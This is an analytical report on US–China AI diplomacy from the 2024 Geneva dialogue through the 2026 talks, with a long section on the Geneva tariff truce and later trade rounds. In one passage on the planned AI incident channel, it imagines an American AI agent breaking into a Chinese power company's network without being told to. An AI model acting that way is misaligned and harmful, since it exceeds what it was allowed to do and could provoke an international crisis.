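A related complaint is that the two governments sent the wrong mix of people. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts. The newsletter Geopolitechs made a similar point within days of the meeting. China's Foreign Ministry has an arms control department that handles international negotiations on AI, but the ministry assigned the talks to the department responsible for relations with the United States. Geopolitechs interpreted this as a sign that Beijing put the relationship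 first, as it did in climate talks with Washington.

The lists of participants only partly support this. Yang was a generalist diplomat, but the officials from technical ministries who came with him should have been able to discuss how China tests and regulates AI. The two Americans in charge were also policy officials. Neither government published a full list of names, so each side's technical knowledge is hard to compare.

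Even if Singer is right, a poor choice of delegates is easy to correct, since the Americans could have asked for the arms control department next time. The choice also followed from what China wanted, because a government seeking relief from export controls would naturally send the diplomats who deal with Washington. The make-up of the delegations is therefore better evidence that the two sides had different aims than a separate reason why no second round followed.

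Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, blames the preparation more than the people. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the Biden-era meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He does not say that he attended, and Sullivan and Wang had been discussing the meeting since January 2024, though public accounts of their preparations contain more about its timing than its agenda. His criticism is plausible, but it would have been a better reason to prepare a second round more carefully than to not hold one.

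### Too little time

The US election offers a simpler explanation. Preparing the first meeting took six months, from the Woodside summit in mid-November 2023 to mid-May 2024. At the same pace, a second round agreed in late August would have taken place at the end of February 2025, about five weeks after Biden left office.

China also had a reason to wait, since the Biden administration might be out of office by January 2025. In May 2024 Geopolitechs noted that the election had put the future of Biden's executive order on AI in doubt, and that Chinese officials and companies had little confidence in American plans to regulate the technology.

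No Chinese official is on record as giving this reason. Sullivan said in Beijing that neither Wang nor Xi had specifically discussed the election with him, although the Chinese recognised that elections and transitions were "sensitive periods". The campaign also did not stop other business. The theatre commanders made contact, and the presidents concluded a difficult agreement on nuclear weapons after the election, with two months of Biden's term left. A second AI meeting should have been easier to arrange than the first, since both governments had already chosen their delegations.

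Time was short, but mainly because neither government had used the summer to prepare. If they had started in June, six months of preparation would have ended in December, before Biden left office. Because of the election, the delay ended the chance of a second round, but the election does not explain why the two governments delayed.

### The nuclear statement as a substitute

The Lima statement may have replaced a second round. It was the most concrete result on AI that the two governments could reach, and Sullivan and Wang could negotiate it without sending delegations. Once the presidents had announced it, they could present it as a result of their promise at Woodside.

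A survey in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, provides some support for the idea that nuclear weapons were the easiest subject. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for US–China talks from 1 to 5, both for their value and for the chance of meaningful progress. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six worked on unofficial talks or AI safety. The former officials rated only two topics as more likely than not to be productive: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair security flaws in open-source software. The sample was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The experts also answered in 2026, after the nuclear agreement, which may have made the subject look easier.

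Kimmel also writes as if the two governments had set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, but neither Lima readout mentions one. If it existed, it would be the best evidence that work on AI had moved into a narrower channel.

The dates weaken this explanation. If the statement took more than a year to negotiate, work on it had begun by the Woodside summit, well before the Geneva dialogue, and the two efforts overlapped for months. China promised a second AI round in August, during the nuclear negotiation, so it evidently did not see one as replacing the other. Neither did Sullivan, who in Lima called the statement a foundation for more work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. The negotiation may still have occupied the few officials who handled both subjects, but no participant has said so.

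### A new administration

The evidence for 2025 is much more direct. Sullivan recommended the dialogue to his successors, but they did not take it up. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety, which made talks with China on the subject a "non-starter". He said the United States "didn't even want it".

Both men worked for Biden and have an interest in blaming Trump, but events in 2026 support their account. In April the American company Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks the White House was exploring a channel with Beijing on AI, and a senior official told reporters that "we should establish a channel of communication". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments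 held talks that September. The rivalry with China and the argument over chips remained, and the biggest change was in how seriously the White House took the risks.

Sullivan also suggests a broader reason in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), where he argues that Trump sees China "through an economic lens, not through a strategic lens". On this view, a dialogue about long-term technological risk was of little use to a president who wanted to sell more to China and get on well with Xi.

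According to the same interview, the Trump administration allowed the American company Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip that it had previously restricted. China thus obtained some of the relief it had sought in Geneva, without an AI dialogue or any published safety commitment in return. Looser controls alone did not bring the talks back, which suggests that export controls may not have been the main obstacle.

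Trump's indifference cannot explain why no second round took place in the eight months between the Geneva dialogue and his inauguration. It also does not show whether China asked for the promised round in 2025. Beijing may have raised it privately and received no answer, or it may have been content not to pursue it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that, as far as he could tell, the Americans were the ones pushing to put AI on the agenda again, but he stressed that he had no inside information.

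### Nobody's job to call the meeting

Chinese officials called the Geneva dialogue part of a "mechanism", but it had few of the features of one. The governments announced no permanent secretariat, no rule for deciding who would host next, and no schedule beyond "at an appropriate time".

The dialogue depended on a few people. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US*, Sullivan recalls that he and Wang prepared the proposal and that the two presidents then ordered the talks. By late January 2025, Biden and Sullivan had left office. Their successors could have continued the dialogue but had no duty to. When American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the summary of Roytburg's Fortune article called the meeting the countries' "first AI dialogue", although they had already held talks in Geneva.

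For comparison, China cut off several military contacts with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When relations improved, the two governments could return to formats that already had names and regular participants, such as the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. The White House readout from Lima lists these talks among the contacts resumed over the previous year.

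The comparison also shows that a standing arrangement can do little when one side does not want to talk. Kimmel recalls that the two countries' defence ministries had a special telephone line for crises. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to use the line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI secretariat would probably have had no more success with the Trump administration in 2025. It might have helped in the summer of 2024, when both governments said they were willing to meet and somebody needed to propose a date. No source makes this argument directly, and it is inferred from what the published agreements left out.

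### Ranking the explanations

This section ranks the factors below by how much evidence there is that each one prevented a second round, which is a stricter test than whether it existed.

| Explanation | Period | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trump administration gave AI safety talks low priority | 2025 | Sullivan and Gewirtz; the change of course in 2026 | Strong |
| The two sides wanted different things | 2024 | Four participants, Sullivan, both governments' statements | Strong that they did; its effect on a second round is inferred |
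| The election left too little time | August 2024 to January 2025 | Dates; Chinese doubts about US policy | Moderate, mostly inferred |
| Nobody had a duty to call the next meeting | Both years | No date or organiser in either government's statements | Moderate, inferred |
| The governments sent the wrong mix of people | 2024 | Singer and Geopolitechs | Weak as a separate cause |
| The nuclear statement replaced a second round | Late 2024 | Timing of the Lima statement; a remark by Kimmel | Weak, inferred |

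The order of the third and fourth explanations is close to a guess. They also depend on each other, since a body required to call meetings would have mattered most when time was short. It is clearer that the first explanation ranks above the rest. A former official says that he handed over the dialogue and saw that his successors did not pursue it in 2025. The only evidence for 2024 is a promise and the lack of a meeting after it, with no public account from anyone who tried to arrange one.

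### Was Geneva to blame?

No one in these accounts blames the venue or the Swiss. The four participants complained about the Chinese delegation's priorities, Singer criticized the choice of delegates, and Hass, speaking in Geneva on the sidelines of a UN conference on AI, criticized the preparation. The only reported fault with the premises seems to have been a broken coffee machine, which The Japan Times mentioned. Sullivan spoke approvingly of Geneva on PBS, saying it had hosted many of the Cold War discussions on nuclear weapons.

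The lack of complaints about the venue is modest evidence in Switzerland's favour. It is only modest because people who describe a failed negotiation rarely discuss where it was held, and most of the interviewers were asking about China. Still, if either delegation had worried about leaks, security or the host promoting its own views, a participant would probably have mentioned it by now.

Even if a second round had been held, it might not have been in Geneva. Neither government named a location in August 2024, and Yang's briefing suggests that Chinese diplomats did not see a third country as the natural place for a mature dialogue. He noted that Sullivan and Wang had held their earlier talks in Vienna, Malta and Bangkok, and had now met at Yanqi Lake, outside the Chinese capital. Their communication, he said, had come "closer and closer to Beijing" and deepened as it did. Sullivan described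 a similar habit between the presidents. When a reporter in Lima asked why Biden had gone to Xi's hotel, Sullivan said the two took turns as host, which he called "my turn, your turn".

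## The Geneva trade talks of May 2025

American and Chinese negotiators returned to Geneva a year after the AI dialogue, this time to discuss tariffs. On 10 and 11 May 2025 they agreed to suspend or cancel most of the duties their countries had imposed on each other that spring, and to keep talking. The two sides had held seven more rounds by September 2026, none in Switzerland.

### How the talks came to Geneva

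The trade war began in February 2025, when Trump put a 10% duty on Chinese goods over immigration and the fentanyl trade. He doubled it to 20% in March. In April he added a separate duty of 34%, China matched it, and both governments quickly raised these duties to 125%, according to Reuters' *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026). With the earlier 20%, the American tariff on Chinese goods reached 145%.

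The trade war was soon hurting both countries. Reuters' *Here's how China agreed to come to the table on Trump's tariffs* (2025), based on interviews with nearly a dozen officials and experts, describes Chinese companies struggling to avoid bankruptcy. The investment bank Nomura estimated that the trade war could eliminate up to 16 million jobs in China. Beijing also worried that Vietnam, India and Japan were negotiating with Washington while it was not. In the United States, Chinese export restrictions had reduced the supply of minerals used in weapons and electronics, and Trump's approval ratings were falling.

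The two governments then disagreed about who should negotiate. One official told Reuters that China's commerce minister had approached his American counterpart, Howard Lutnick, but the Americans rejected the minister as too junior. Trump wanted to deal with Xi directly. Beijing would not risk that, partly because Trump had berated the Ukrainian president in public that February. It instead chose He Lifeng, a vice-premier with direct access to Xi, which satisfied Washington.

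Switzerland's foreign ministry told Reuters that it had offered to organise a meeting in Geneva during recent contacts in Washington and Beijing. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce* (2025) goes further and credits Switzerland with convincing the two governments to meet. In this account, Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister and that year's president, flew to Washington in late April to "prod" US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent towards dialogue, and Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis was in Beijing the same week, arguing against the tariff war.

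The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *International trade* (2025) gives a less dramatic account of the Washington trip. It says that Keller-Sutter and Economics Minister Guy Parmelin met Bessent on 24 April, on the fringes of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank spring meetings, and discussed American tariffs on Switzerland. Keller-Sutter may have raised China too. But Chinese officials also met Bessent around the spring meetings, and China maintained that the Geneva talks took place at Washington's request, as Swissinfo's *United States and China start tariff talks in Geneva* reported. The tariffs had already given both governments reason enough to talk, so Switzerland probably influenced where they met more than whether they met.

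Bessent said he had at first planned to go to Geneva only for trade talks with the Swiss, according to Michigan Public (2025), an American radio station. Geneva was therefore partly a choice of convenience, although the Swiss offer would have made the city easier for China to accept.

### Two days at Villa Saladin

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American team. He Lifeng brought Liao Min, a vice finance minister who had negotiated during the first US–China trade war, as Swissinfo reported. The delegations met at Villa Saladin, an 18th-century house overlooking the lake, which the Swiss state inherited in 1973 and uses as its UN ambassador's residence, according to PBS. The organisers had kept the location secret, and journalists had speculated about the World Trade Organization and the Intercontinental Hotel before Dupraz-Dobias (2025), in *Daily Brief*, confirmed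 the villa.

The delegations talked for about eight hours on the Saturday (Reuters, 2025) and met again on the Sunday. Greer later said that they had discussed the most difficult issues outdoors, with a view of the lake. The American team partly credited the venue for the "very constructive" negotiations. This praise may partly reflect politeness towards the hosts, but nobody is on record praising the hotel used for the 2024 talks.

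Switzerland provided the premises for the trade talks, though it remains unproven that it did so for the AI talks. It stayed out of the trade negotiations. Keller-Sutter had said beforehand that her government would provide the venue and take no part in the content, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. The Swiss government's *Switzerland's good offices* (2025) lists the meeting under Switzerland's role as host state, not as mediation. The Diplomat calls the Swiss effort "quiet mediation", but also writes that Swiss officials did not sit at the table or draft any text.

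Swiss ministers were much more visible than in 2024. On Friday 9 May, Keller-Sutter and Parmelin met He, and then Bessent and Greer. According to The Diplomat, they used these meetings to settle the agenda and logistics of the US–China talks. But the Swiss government reported that they discussed world trade policy and the revision of the Swiss–Chinese free trade agreement with He, and US tariffs on Swiss goods with the Americans.

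Trump had threatened Switzerland with a 31% tariff in April, then capped it at 10% for 90 days. Keller-Sutter called her talks with Bessent "disappointing" because they brought no relief, Blackburn (2025) reported for Euronews. Switzerland and the US agreed to speed up their negotiations, according to USTR's *Readout of Ambassador Jamieson Greer's Meeting with Switzerland* (2025). On the US–China meeting, Keller-Sutter told reporters she was "delighted" at the success of Switzerland's good offices. Cardinals had just elected Pope Leo XIV, and she hoped the Holy Spirit would next inspire the US and Chinese delegations, Swissinfo reported.

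On Monday 12 May Bessent said that Switzerland and Britain were at the front of the queue for a trade deal. Swissinfo's *US says Switzerland at ‘front of queue’ for trade deal* linked the remark to the successful hosting. The advantage did not last, since Trump put much higher tariffs on Swiss goods that August. Still, hosting had let the Swiss meet the two Americans who were negotiating over Swiss exports during the weekend of the talks. Switzerland was neutral between its guests but wanted something from both, and neither seems to have objected.

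### The 90-day truce

The two governments published the same joint statement on 12 May, the White House as *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) and Xinhua as *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). In it, both governments promised to cut their tariffs by 14 May.

Each government first cancelled the increases it had made after the original 34% duty, which brought the rate down from 125% to 34%. It then suspended 24 of those 34 points for 90 days, leaving a 10% duty, 115 percentage points lower than before. The separate American fentanyl duty of 20% stayed in place, as the law firm Fredrikson (2025) explains, so the headline rates were 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American ones. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

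The trade consultation mechanism also began with this statement, in which the governments agreed to "establish a mechanism to continue discussions". They named He as the Chinese representative and Bessent and Greer as the American ones. The representatives could meet alternately in China and the United States, or in a third country if both sides agreed. Lower-ranking officials could hold separate consultations when needed.

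Two weeks later the Trump administration accused China of breaking the agreement, and China blamed the United States. They argued over rare earths, student visas and the advanced chips used for AI. Trump and Xi spoke by phone in early June and agreed on another round.

### Seven rounds in other cities

The Trump administration asked the British government at short notice to host the London round, according to Sky News' *Diplomatic win for UK hosting US-China trade talks* (2025). London was convenient, and British officials thought their improving relations with China made it more workable than Brussels or another EU capital. They also hoped that hosting Bessent and his colleagues would help with Britain's own tariff deal, much as the Swiss had. The British provided the venue and logistics but took no part in the talks, according to Value the Markets' *US and China are holding trade talks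 in London*.

Lutnick joined the American team at the trade talks in London, according to Fortune (2025). The two governments were openly arguing about chips at the time, and his Commerce Department administers the export controls, which the US government had kept out of the AI talks.

The July round took place in Stockholm "at the joint request of the parties", according to the Swedish government's *Sweden hosts trade dialogue between United States and People's Republic of China* (2025). The head of ISDP, a Swedish research institute, pointed to Sweden's long history as a neutral mediator and to the milder tone of the new Chinese ambassador in *Niklas Swanström in the South China Morning Post* (2025). The two governments chose Sweden even though it had given up that neutrality when it joined NATO in 2024. They agreed to keep the lower tariffs in force beyond the August deadline in the White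 House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

The talks moved next to Madrid, in September. In *Spain hosts trade talks between the US and China* (2025), the Spanish Foreign Ministry thanked both countries for choosing the city. The economist Sander Tordoir, quoted in Bermingham's *Player or playground?*, was less pleased. He found it striking that the two powers were settling their disputes on European soil while largely sidelining Europe.

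From October 2025 the rounds followed the presidents' travel plans. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur shortly before Trump and Xi met in Busan. In March 2026 the negotiators met in Paris, at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (Li, *Latest round of China-U.S. talks reaffirm commitment to managing differences*, 2026). They were preparing for Trump's planned trip to Beijing, according to the Associated Press (*Bessent leads U.S. talks with China ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

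The next round took place in South Korea on 13 May, the day before Trump's state visit to China began (Patrick and Magnier, 2026). The delegations did not leave Incheon airport for it, according to *Details from China-US trade talks in ROK* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2026). In September, just before Xi's visit to the White House, He Lifeng travelled to New York and Washington (Xinhua, *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus*, 2026).

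The news agency AFP reported that Chinese officials described London as the first meeting of the new mechanism. But their numbering of the rounds starts with Geneva, since Wang's *Sino-US trade talks seen as key to stability* counts Paris as the sixth.

| Round | Dates | Place | Host's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–11 May 2025 | Geneva | Neutral | Reuters |
| 2 | 9–10 June 2025 | London | NATO member | White House |
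| 3 | 28–29 July 2025 | Stockholm | NATO member | Swedish government |
| 4 | From 14 September 2025 | Madrid | NATO member | Spanish Foreign Ministry |
| 5 | October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | Non-aligned | Wang |
| 6 | 15–16 March 2026 | Paris | NATO member | Li |
| 7 | 13 May 2026 | Incheon, near Seoul | US treaty ally | Meng and colleagues |
| 8 | 20–23 September 2026 | New York and Washington | One of the two parties | Xinhua |

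Five of the seven later rounds took place in countries allied to the United States, so China evidently did not insist on a neutral host. The joint statement had treated third countries as the exception, but the negotiators did not meet in either of their own countries until the eighth round. In July 2026 they needed no host, since Bessent, Greer and He spoke by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit (Axios, *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026).

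There is no public evidence that either government considered Geneva again, or that anything about the first round put them off. They seem to have chosen London for the second round because it was convenient and the timing was good, and later venues mostly suited the presidents' schedules.

### What the AI talks had lacked

Geneva hosted both the AI dialogue and the first round of trade talks, so the choice of city does not explain why only the trade talks continued. Switzerland did more for the trade talks in 2025 than it had for the AI dialogue, offering its help in Washington and Beijing and lending a state residence. But the negotiators reached further agreements in other cities without Swiss involvement.

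Low expectations do not explain the difference either, because American officials were just as cautious before the trade talks as they had been before the AI dialogue. Bessent had warned that the weekend would not produce a major trade agreement, and Chinese officials had internally downgraded the talks to a "meeting", Reuters reported.

The trade negotiators of 2025 had far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024. Bessent and Greer were members of Trump's cabinet, and He Lifeng could speak for Xi. The tariffs rested on Trump's executive orders and on announcements by a Chinese government commission, so both governments could change them within days. The acting special envoy and the department head at the 2024 talks could not have made promises of that size. Higher rank alone might not have helped them much, because AI risk involved nothing as easy to count,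 trade and reverse as a tariff.

Failure of the trade talks would also have been expensive. Swissinfo reported that China's exports to the United States had already fallen by about 18% in April. Neither government faced a comparable loss if the AI talks produced nothing.

The most useful part of the joint statement may have been its time limit. Like the AI dialogue, the trade mechanism began without a secretariat or a timetable, but the suspended tariffs would return after 90 days unless the two governments acted. That gave the named representatives a reason to call the next meeting, whereas the promised second round on AI had no deadline. The governments have kept renewing the truce, most recently by two months, to January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey* (2026).

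At the eighth round, the two sides also agreed to add a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and a working group on agriculture to the mechanism. During that round they held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

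## The return of US–China AI talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington later that week, and again in Shenzhen in November. The two governments now have a named dialogue and a plan to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By early December they had not explained how the warnings would work, and there was no public sign that the dialogue had met since New York.

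### An announcement in Beijing

Trump's state visit to China began on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva dialogue. At the summit, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but the US government at first issued no matching statement. This was odd, because White House officials had been exploring a channel with Beijing for weeks and seemed more interested in the subject than Chinese officials were.

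In August 2024, China had also been more definite than the United States about a second round of talks, which never took place. The May announcement was therefore weak evidence that talks would follow.

The chip industry still had a presence at the presidents' summits. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended both the Beijing summit and the September summit in Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

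### Trade negotiators take over

The trade negotiators took the next step when He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit to the United States. China Daily's report that day, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and covers AI in one sentence at the end. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reports that the officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating that channel.

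Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. "First" applied only to that mechanism, which was separate from the Geneva dialogue, and the ministry did not deny that the Geneva dialogue had taken place.

All three named negotiators were economic officials, whereas diplomats and a White House security official had led the talks in Geneva. AI specialists may have accompanied Bessent and He Lifeng in New York, since neither government published a full list of participants. Bessent and He brought political authority and a working relationship that dated back to the tariff talks at Villa Saladin.

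### Two nearly identical texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late that Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and a Chinese release followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews, quotes the passages on AI from both. In both releases, the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", promise another exchange and provide for a channel for incidents.

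The two governments must have drafted this wording together, which they had not done in Geneva. "Risks and benefits" combines the American interest in risk with the broader discussion that China had preferred, although officials could still discuss the benefits without addressing the risks.

The most visible difference is the name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so the American name makes the talks sound narrower and more futuristic than they are. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its September text and in its account of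 the Shenzhen meeting.

The two versions also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Only the American wording would have allowed a meeting in October. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also refers to the "next round", which implies that New York was the first.

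Neither passage mentions export controls or the UN's role in governing AI. China had raised both in its 2024 readout, and the United States had complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. Leaving all of this out probably made a common text possible, but it also made the text very short.

According to a separate item in the Chinese release, the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The governments also planned a channel for AI incidents, but published no rule for an incident involving both AI and the armed forces.

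### How the incident channel would work

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said each government should be able to warn the other promptly and directly about serious AI incidents. Such warnings could also serve the purpose he gave for the wider dialogue, which was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

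He may have had in mind a case such as an AI agent built by an American company breaking into a Chinese power company's network without anyone having told it to. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might well take it for an attack by the American government. The American government could quickly warn them that it was an accident, and perhaps tell them how to stop it. To do so, it would have to learn of the incident, judge it serious enough to report, and send the warning to someone in Beijing with the authority to act. That official would then have to believe the warning.

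The published texts do not settle any of these steps. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

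The threshold may be the hardest of these to define. If it is too low, officials will receive so many reports of routine software failures that they stop paying attention, while a threshold that is too high may delay the first warning until after the other side has responded. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning could reveal a weakness in a company's model or in their own networks. A state that had used AI for a deliberate attack would be very unlikely to announce it, so the channel is mainly useful for accidents and for acts by people neither government controls.

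Responsibility for an incident can also be hard to assign. EconoTimes describes Bessent's plan as covering incidents that involve a country's own models. But developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download such a model and run it elsewhere. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model against an American bank, Beijing might know less about the incident than Washington did. A government also cannot pass on a warning that a company has not given it, and neither text requires companies to report.

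How well the channel works would depend partly on who staffs it. Economic officials negotiated it, but they are not an obvious choice for judging at short notice whether a model is out of control. Technical agencies could assess an incident better, though they might have less access to the leaders who would decide on a response.

The channel is much less well specified than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it. American and Soviet negotiators signed the agreement for that link in Geneva in June 1963, with an annex that set out the cable route, a back-up radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. The link connected two governments that controlled their own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies run many of the AI systems that could cause an incident. Crisis lines between the United States and China also have a poor record.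 In 2023 China did not answer an American call about the balloon, a problem that good equipment would not have fixed.

### Shenzhen and military AI

Before the next summit, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Such an exchange would be more practical than anything the two governments had announced after the Geneva talks. Testers could compare how they look for dangerous capabilities without sharing the models. The methods may also be sensitive, however, because a good test for hacking ability shows what a capable hacker would try.

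Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as calling the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

His wording leaves it unclear which military decisions should involve humans. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the decision to start an operation, after which drones could choose targets without a human. Later in the interview he returned to the narrower version, saying that no "major military operation" should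 begin without human involvement.

The Chinese account does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is reported only as Xi's view of what the countries should do, and his remarks do not mention the armed forces. The account also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but gives no details on AI.

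| Meeting in 2026 | AI outcome in American statements or press reports | AI outcome in Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No matching statement at first | A dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | Discussion of a channel for AI concerns | First AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism |
| Washington, 23–25 September | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next exchange "by November", incident channel | AI Dialogue, next exchange "in November", incident channel |
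| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in major military decisions | Xi's call for coordination on safety and for human control |

The two governments published the same result only in Washington. In May, China had announced something that the United States did not at first confirm, and the reverse happened in November. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publicize, or he may have presented a friendly exchange of principles as an agreement. More than a week after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

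The Lima statement of 2024 is still a stronger commitment by China than the understanding Bessent described. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it in almost the same words. The evidence for the much broader understanding is a television interview with Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

### The exchange promised for November

There is no public evidence that the AI dialogue met separately in November, and no venue or head of delegation is known. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a round of the dialogue.

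The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange. Both texts used the word "exchange", which could describe a few minutes of talk at a summit, and Bessent had presented Shenzhen as the occasion for advancing the dialogue. If the conversation did count, the governments technically kept their promise, but two presidents with tariffs and Taiwan to discuss would not have compared methods for testing AI models.

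Officials could also have met on the sidelines of the summit without announcing it. Bessent was in Shenzhen, and both governments had good reasons to keep technical talks out of the news while they argued about chips. Or the meeting may have been postponed. The evidence does not show which of these happened, though a full round led by Bessent and He Lifeng would have been hard to hide, and China had publicised their earlier rounds.

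Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to Reuters, they still have the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to discuss there. As of 5 December, neither government was known to have announced a round of AI talks at the summit.

### A new dialogue, not a second round

The two governments have presented the 2026 talks as a fresh start. Bessent spoke of "establishing a new dialogue with China", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Both Washington texts also refer to establishing a dialogue, and neither passage on AI mentions Geneva or the second round that China had announced in 2024.

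The Trump administration had shown no interest in the dialogue it inherited from Biden, so it had little reason to describe the New York meeting as the second in a series. China's decision not to do so is more surprising, because in 2024 its diplomats had called the Geneva meeting the first of a "mechanism". They may have seen no use in reminding Trump of his predecessor, and the commerce ministry may have preferred to count from its own first meeting. No Chinese official has publicly given either reason.

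The substance of the talks has changed less than their format. The two governments are again discussing AI risks at Track I level, and human control has remained a theme from Lima to Shenzhen. But they have kept almost none of the Geneva format. They have changed the officials in charge and the name of the dialogue, and have linked it to a trade process that did not exist in 2024.

### What had changed since 2024

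The most persuasive explanation for the talks' return is that AI had become a more immediate security problem. In 2024 Chinese officials could treat American worries about powerful systems as theoretical. In 2026 the White House began exploring a channel to Beijing within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. The timing does not prove that one led to the other, but the new arrangement is a channel for urgent warnings, which would be of little use against a danger decades away.

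The United States also had a grievance over cyberattacks. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in them. As a defence, he proposed that American companies keep their technological lead, rather than that the two governments agree on limits. This suggests he sees the incident channel as a supplement to competition, and perhaps one that requires little effort.

The presidents' own interest is harder to judge. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), originally from The Manila Times, contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In 2024 the American side had pressed its concerns about losing control of AI. Two years later Xi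 was using that language more readily than Trump, though his words did not commit him to any action.

Trump agreed to the dialogue and the channel, whatever he thought of the danger. He was under some pressure at home, where prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation of AI, and a channel to Beijing let him respond without new regulation.

The choice of the Treasury probably helped as well. Bessent had met He Lifeng repeatedly since May 2025, and the two had kept talking through several disputes. The negotiators in 2026 could add AI to an agenda they were already preparing, whereas Sullivan and Wang Yi had to arrange an AI meeting from scratch in 2024, and no one was obliged to arrange another. The negotiators in 2026 also had more deadlines, because Trump and Xi planned four meetings that year, while Biden and Xi met once in 2024, after the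 American election.

This arrangement may make the AI talks depend on a trade relationship that could break down over soybeans or minerals. Negotiators who handle both subjects may also be tempted to exchange concessions between them, for example by offering chips in return for safety commitments. The United States refused to consider such an exchange in 2024, and neither government has said that it would make one.

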